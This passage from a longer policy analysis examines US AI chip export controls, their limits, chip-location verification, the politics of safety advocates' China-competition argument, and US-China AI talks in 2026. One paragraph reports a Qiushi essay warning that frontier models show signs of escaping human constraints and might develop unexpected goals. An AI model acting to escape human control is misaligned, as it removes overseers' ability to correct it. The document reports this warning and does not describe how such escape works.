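Better training methods also weaken the controls over time, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. If they halved it every year, a result that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2026 would take about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> in 2030. A data centre could then reproduce it in about eight months with 760 H100s running at 40% of their advertised speed. BIS lets overseas data centres rent that many to Chinese companies under its November 2026 rule. BIS could lower its thresholds to keep up, but it would have to restrict more and more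 ordinary computers.

Chip controls do more to limit who can train the strongest models than who can use dangerous ones. They have only partly limited training in China, where several companies have stayed within months of the frontier.

### Tools for later safety rules

A government that wants to regulate frontier AI needs to know who has large amounts of compute and how they use it. Export controls have given officials some practice at finding this out. BIS has a way of measuring chips and can require data centres abroad to check their customers, and Congress may soon make exporters track where their chips are. Supporters hope governments can later use the same tools to enforce domestic safety rules or an international agreement.

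The main obstacle to using chip controls for AI safety within the United States is that they apply only to exports. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, where buyers need no export licence. The Chip Security Act would also cover only chips leaving the country. Nvidia sells many of the same chips at home and abroad, so those used in the United States could support location checks too, but Congress would have to pass another law to require them.

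The tools' usefulness would also depend on the kind of law Congress passed. Lifland favours limits on the compute companies use for AI research. To enforce them, officials would need a reliable count of each company's chips and some way to tell research from ordinary customer service workloads. According to Parekh, Amodei now prefers to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Under that approach, regulators would rely mainly on tests, audits and outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and would have much less use for a register of chips.

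BIS could already have used export licences to promote safety, but so far no administration has put safety conditions into practice. BIS could have required buyers of H200s in China to test models for dangerous abilities, or G42 to report large training runs. Neither the January 2026 rule for China nor the July 2026 rule for the Emirates included such duties. The AI diffusion rule came closest, with its security standards for model weights, but BIS never enforced it.

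### Could the tools support an agreement with China?

An agreement to limit dangerous training would need more than location checks. Each country would have to declare its large clusters, convince the other that it had no secret ones, and let inspectors confirm what the declared clusters were doing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which describes the ping method, also discusses chips that could report how much compute a training run used and how its cluster was configured. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but inspectors can often compensate if governments give them enough access to data centres.

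Secret clusters would be difficult to rule out. At 40% of its advertised 16-bit speed, an H100 performs about 1.25 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations in a year. A developer could therefore complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year with

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (1.25 × 10<sup>22</sup>) = 8,000 H100s.

That is about 1% of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Export controls have created part of the problem that an agreement would have to solve, because owners of smuggled chips are the least likely to declare them. If American companies had sold those chips openly, both governments would know more about where they went, but China would also have more compute.

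American law cannot make Chinese companies such as Huawei put tracking mechanisms in their chips, so China would have to require them itself or let inspectors count the chips. It would presumably demand the same access to American data centres, which hold far more compute. American companies have so far objected to tracking even for the chips they export.

Governments have used tools of rivalry to verify agreements before. The United States and the Soviet Union built spy satellites to watch each other's missile sites, then relied on them to check compliance with their 1972 arms control agreements, in which they promised not to interfere with the satellites. But those satellites could photograph a missile silo without Soviet help, whereas a location check requires the chip's owner to keep the chip switched on and connected. Beijing already suspects that American chips contain backdoors, so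 both sides would need to examine the design and trust it.

The controls haven't stopped the US and Chinese governments from talking. Condon reported that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to share information on AI's dangers and coordinate efforts to keep it safe. The White House also announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. These steps are much weaker than limits on training, and neither requires chip tracking.

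Amodei's September essay proposing an AI slowdown called for international coordination, but it also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Chinese officials dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). From Beijing's perspective, an agreement on those terms would slow AI everywhere while keeping China behind.

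Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept permanent second place, so any slowdown must be mutual. In his view, Washington must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage such a deal. It could tighten chip controls if Beijing refused, and offer more chips in return for limits that inspectors could verify. Amodei wants to keep the controls in place while negotiating, which preserves the pressure but leaves Washington less to offer. The Trump administration, by contrast, offered H200 chips in return for 25% of the proceeds, before any agreement on safety.

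## What did the competition argument gain and cost safety advocates?

Safety advocates argued that chip controls would help the United States compete with China, and so came to work alongside senior Republicans. The bills the advocates supported came closer to becoming law than any federal measure on how American companies build frontier models. The advocates probably deserve only part of the credit, because the bills had other powerful supporters who cared little about AI safety. The advocates also made an enemy of Nvidia and endorsed the idea of an AI race with China, which the White House uses to argue against regulation.

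### Would the chip bills have advanced anyway?

The AI OVERWATCH Act probably would have cleared committee without safety advocates' help. Brian Mast introduced it ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales. FDD Action lists its six original cosponsors, all of whom are Republicans. ModelRepublic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* notes that several of them chair committees and that Microsoft endorsed the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gave Republicans its fact sheet just before the committee voted, but the 42 to 2 margin is too wide for a fact sheet to have decided the result.

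Safety advocates have a stronger claim to credit for the Chip Security Act. Before Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had proposed estimating chips' locations by timing their replies. Cotton could have demanded tracking anyway, but tracking is easier to require when researchers have worked out how companies might comply. The advocates' technical work probably mattered more than their arguments about competition with China.

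The chip bills might not have done as well if advocates had presented them as safety measures. The nearest comparison is a bill that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would make developers submit advanced models for testing, including for loss of human control. A year later it was not law, while chip bills had won votes by wide margins in both chambers.

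That comparison favours the competition argument, but the two kinds of bill also impose costs on different companies. Microsoft could endorse the AI OVERWATCH Act because Nvidia would bear most of the cost, whereas a testing law would apply to Microsoft itself. Chip bills might therefore have been easier to pass no matter how their supporters described them.

Polls give little reason to think voters needed to hear about China before they would support AI safety rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep safety rules for AI even if development slowed. But the advocates were trying to persuade a few dozen lawmakers, and nobody appears to have published a test of how lawmakers respond when the same chip bill is presented with different arguments.

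### Did the alliance help with other AI laws?

The 2026 defence bill offers a rough test of the competition argument. In late 2025 safety groups wanted Congress to add the GAIN AI Act to the bill and to keep out a federal override of state AI laws. The White House wanted the opposite in both cases. Negotiators left out both measures, so the safety groups failed to get the GAIN AI Act, which they had promoted by talking about China, but succeeded in keeping out the override, which they had opposed mostly by talking about families and communities.

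The campaign to protect state laws had its own Republican supporters. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the July 2025 amendment that removed the moratorium from the budget bill. She was mainly worried about children and about musicians whose voices AI can copy. Advocates could therefore find Republican allies on domestic regulation without mentioning China.

The two campaigns overlapped somewhat. Jim Banks promoted the GAIN AI Act on the podcast of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who had opposed the moratorium. Brad Carson, ARI's president, went on to run a political group, Public First Action, with the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart. Anthropic gave the group $20 million in early 2026. The group's first advertisements supported Blackburn and Pete Ricketts, the Nebraska Republican who leads the Senate version of the MATCH Act.

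This is the best sign of a working relationship that covers both chips and domestic rules. It doesn't show that cooperation on one led to cooperation on the other, because $20 million would have made the group useful to Republicans even if its members had never discussed chip exports.

Supporting chip controls didn't commit Republicans to stronger rules at home. The House draft on frontier AI would override some state laws. No public evidence links the draft's safety provisions to relationships advocates built through the chip bills.

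Safety advocates gained standing as people to ask about chips. In late 2026, Reuters and Marketplace quoted safety groups on the politics of the chip bills. The advocates can offer lawmakers hardware expertise that few others have, which would be useful if Congress ever wanted to regulate large training runs.

### How the race became an argument against regulation

Opponents of regulation didn't need to learn the China argument from safety advocates. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* notes that the institute was already tracking the argument in April 2023. That year, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation, quoted by Transformer, that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

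The competition argument became federal policy in July 2025, when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The plan directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, so that a state with burdensome rules might receive less. This was a loss for safety advocates, but the plan also recommended two things they wanted: better enforcement of chip controls and exploring location verification.

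The campaign for the moratorium used similar language. Lawfare quotes advertisements warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand" and a lobbyist who argued that a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow the country down. After Congress twice refused to override state laws, Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court. He justified the order partly by citing a race with America's adversaries, though three days earlier he had announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

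If the administration had taken the race argument as seriously as Amodei did, it would have been reluctant to sell those chips. It accepted the argument as a reason to oppose regulation but not to restrict sales.

Trump has continued to put the AI race first. In September 2026 he told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). After agreeing with Xi that month on an alert system for AI incidents, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

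All this would very likely have happened even if no safety advocate had mentioned China, but the advocates made the competition argument harder to answer. A lobbyist who opposes a testing law can now quote the head of Anthropic on how much depends on staying ahead. To reply, an advocate has to explain that the US lead is important enough to justify restricting Nvidia's sales but not so fragile that 90 days of testing would erase it. That position is coherent but hard to explain in a short meeting with a member of Congress.

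Chip controls may also have drawn effort away from rules on American developers. The Cairo Review argues that a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI, common in 2021 and 2022, turned into a focus on China. But safety groups also campaigned for state laws on frontier developers, with some success. Lobbyists' time is limited, so chip bills must have displaced other work, but it is impossible to say how much without knowing how the groups divided their staff and budgets.

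### The critics of race rhetoric

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, has made the most sustained criticism of the competition argument. He called the race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" and fears that it could come true because people believe it, writing that "the world should not be lost on the basis of a fiction". In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, he argues that American companies are racing towards AI as capable as humans, while China has longer-term development goals. In The Wire China, he adds that companies use the race framing to demand the "scrapping of state regulation" and access to copyrighted data.

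Ó hÉigeartaigh's description of China fit the evidence better when he wrote it than it did by late 2026. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Chinese developers now talk openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies are coming to expect human-level AI but not yet systems far beyond it. China may always have been more interested than Ó hÉigeartaigh thought, or American talk of a race may have helped to create a rival. The second explanation would support his warning.

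Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the paper that much of the Transformer article is based on. The article describes export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation as parts of one industry agenda. This description is less convincing for chip controls, since most of the industry has fought them. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that in September a trade group whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google asked Congress to leave the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. Anthropic was the notable exception to the lobbying.

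The Lawfare article objects to the race metaphor because a race has a finish line, while the development of military AI just continues. It also argues that knowledge about AI leaks, so a leader can't keep its discoveries for long. The short gap between American and Chinese models supports this second point. But leaking knowledge is also a reason to restrict chips, because a Chinese developer can read an American paper and still lack the machines to use it.

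Other critics focus on Amodei. Babic and Wong (2026) argue in *Fortune* that Anthropic stresses safety at home while its chief executive has "stoked a narrative of an arms race abroad". When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) advised governments to take the warning seriously but not use it as cover for "escalating rivalry with Beijing".

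Amodei had answered this in an essay that January, arguing that denying China chips would give democracies a buffer and that they could use some of it to build AI more carefully. His earlier essay on DeepSeek had not explained how a lead would help safety. He has also opposed using the race with China as an argument against regulation. In the *New York Times* in June 2025, he criticised the proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

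Amodei's record is therefore more consistent than Babic and Wong suggest. The weakness in his strategy is that he can't make the government adopt both halves of it. Officials can agree that America must stay ahead, and then decide not to use any of the lead to proceed more cautiously.

### The attacks on "doomers"

Nvidia tried to break up the alliance by telling Republicans that their partners were AI safety advocates. Before the Senate approved the GAIN AI Act in October 2025, the company presented it as the work of "doomers", people who fear that AI could destroy humanity, according to *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*. The article estimated that Nvidia could make as much as $50 billion a year from AI chips in China.

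Banks, who wrote the measure, called it an "America First amendment" and said he didn't know how anybody could be against it. The Senate approved it despite lobbying that shocked Republicans who supported the bill. Negotiators later dropped it, but White House objections explain that better than the "America First" label does.

The advocates had left themselves open to this attack. ARI's letter on the GAIN AI Act did not mention safety, so Nvidia could present a concern that ARI discussed openly elsewhere as a hidden agenda. If ARI had said in the letter that it also worried about losing control of AI, some Republicans might have been less interested, but Nvidia would have found it harder to accuse ARI of hiding that concern.

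In January 2026, opponents of the AI OVERWATCH Act used the competition argument against it. Laura Loomer, an activist close to Trump, called the bill "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight", according to Briefly's *MAGA targets Brian Mast over AI chips regulation*. Brian Mast replied that his job was "not to be a yes-man to David Sacks" or to Jensen Huang. He also accused the influencers opposing the bill of siding with a "woke DEI company", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

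A drawback of the competition argument is that it doesn't settle whether selling China a chip helps or hurts the United States. Opponents of export controls can always reply that sales keep China dependent on American technology, and both sides were now claiming to be tougher on China.

The attack on Mast seems to have backfired. A source told Reuters that the coordinated campaign had improved the bill's chances, and the committee approved it within days. The campaign clearly did not deter members, though many had probably already decided how to vote.

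In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, also attacked Anthropic over regulation, accusing it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blaming it for the spread of state AI laws. He would probably have done so even if Anthropic had never mentioned chips. Nvidia, by contrast, had little reason to spend money fighting safety groups until they threatened its sales.

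### Chinese researchers

There is little evidence that the argument damaged relations with Chinese researchers. In one public case, Yao Shunyu, a physicist who had worked at Anthropic, wrote in October 2025 that the company's statements about China were a large part of why he had left for Google DeepMind. Anthropic had recently barred Chinese-controlled companies from using its models, so he may have been reacting to that more than to its views on chips.

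Scientific contacts have continued. Chinese and Western scientists began a series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in 2023, a year after the first chip controls, and issued a joint statement in Shanghai in July 2025. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". But a Chinese university could hardly have said much else after a summit hosted by China's president, and public statements wouldn't reveal whether individual Chinese scientists had quietly ended contact.

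The rhetoric may do harm in other ways. *Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) examines anti-Chinese racial rhetoric in talk of an AI arms race. Safety advocates mostly write about the Chinese government and its army, but they cannot control how others use the same argument.

### Have the controls prevented talks with Beijing?

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, 19 months after the first chip controls. Chinese officials used the talks to complain about American restrictions. Two months later, Beijing suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. Beijing was therefore willing to break off talks in protest, but had not done so over chips.

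Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, while American policy on chips was changing:

| Meeting | American policy on chips | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | BIS had approved hundreds of thousands of H200s | Nothing signed |
| Washington, September | Officials kept chip controls out of the talks | A channel for handling AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | BIS had announced tighter rules three days earlier | Agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions |

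If chip controls were the main obstacle to a US-China agreement on AI, the talks should have achieved the most in May, after Washington loosened the controls. But the May talks ended without a signed agreement, and the licensed chips still weren't being delivered in September (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The most specific promise came in November, just after Washington had tightened the controls. Three meetings are too few to establish a pattern, though, and both leaders had other reasons to want them to go well.

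Before the September summit, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, describes those controls as the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Keeping them out of the talks let American officials discuss AI incidents without a long argument about Nvidia, but it also meant giving up the chance to offer chips in return for safety commitments.

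Beijing objected strongly to the November rule. Its foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" that went against what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington enforced the rule. Trump arrived in Shenzhen shortly afterwards. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) writes that Xi welcomed him at the airport, which Xi had never done for another foreign leader.

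After the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement. Trump said they would also have "joint guardrails". China's published record of the meeting is short and adds little, according to the LessWrong post, so it is unclear how committed Beijing considers itself.

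### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), roughly "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance". The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not expect and even threaten human survival.

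Safety advocates in the West make almost the same argument. According to the LessWrong post, the analyst Matt Sheehan called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. However, the essay may represent the journal's own view, according to the post, and it does not call for slowing AI down.

The essay is the best evidence that the controls harm cooperation. It blamed "individual countries", plainly meaning the United States, for repeatedly imposing unilateral export controls. It said these had eroded trust between the major powers and held up work on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. It recommended that cooperation start with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health.

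Beijing also has an interest in making this complaint, because it wants the controls lifted. Events contradicted part of it within days, when Trump and Xi reached their agreement on military AI, one of the areas the essay described as difficult. The two sides had also taken a small step towards assessing risks jointly. Bessent had told an audience in New York that they expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

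On 27 November the journal published a shorter article that repeated the warning about human survival. It left out the complaint about export controls, but it summarised only the first part of the essay, so the omission probably doesn't mean Beijing had softened its position.

### Do the controls give Beijing a reason to talk?

Export controls may give Beijing a reason to negotiate. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged after the May summit that Beijing hoped to head off new tariffs and export controls. The two governments had already traded concessions on controls. In November 2025 Washington suspended a rule that extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, and Beijing suspended restrictions on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics.

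Those bargains were about trade. None of the agreements on AI is known to have involved a change in chip controls, so there is little sign that the controls led Beijing to negotiate on safety. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI, which limits what Beijing would concede to have them removed. Beijing's refusal to let in most of the H200s it was offered suggests the same.

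The political scientist Sarah Kreps gave ABC News a broader explanation for the slow progress. She said both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes it very difficult "to take aggressive action together". Chip controls are one part of that competition, and the rest would remain if they were removed.

So far the controls appear to have made little difference to whether the two governments talk. They could matter more once the talks reach subjects that need trust. A hotline needs little of it, but a limit on training would require Chinese officials to let inspectors into data centres and trust Washington not to use what it learned to tighten the controls.

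Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Overseas data centres with large Chinese customers have until 17 February to obtain licences. If BIS refuses many of these licences, Beijing will have to decide whether to carry out the countermeasures it has threatened and whether to let a dispute over chips interrupt the talks on AI.
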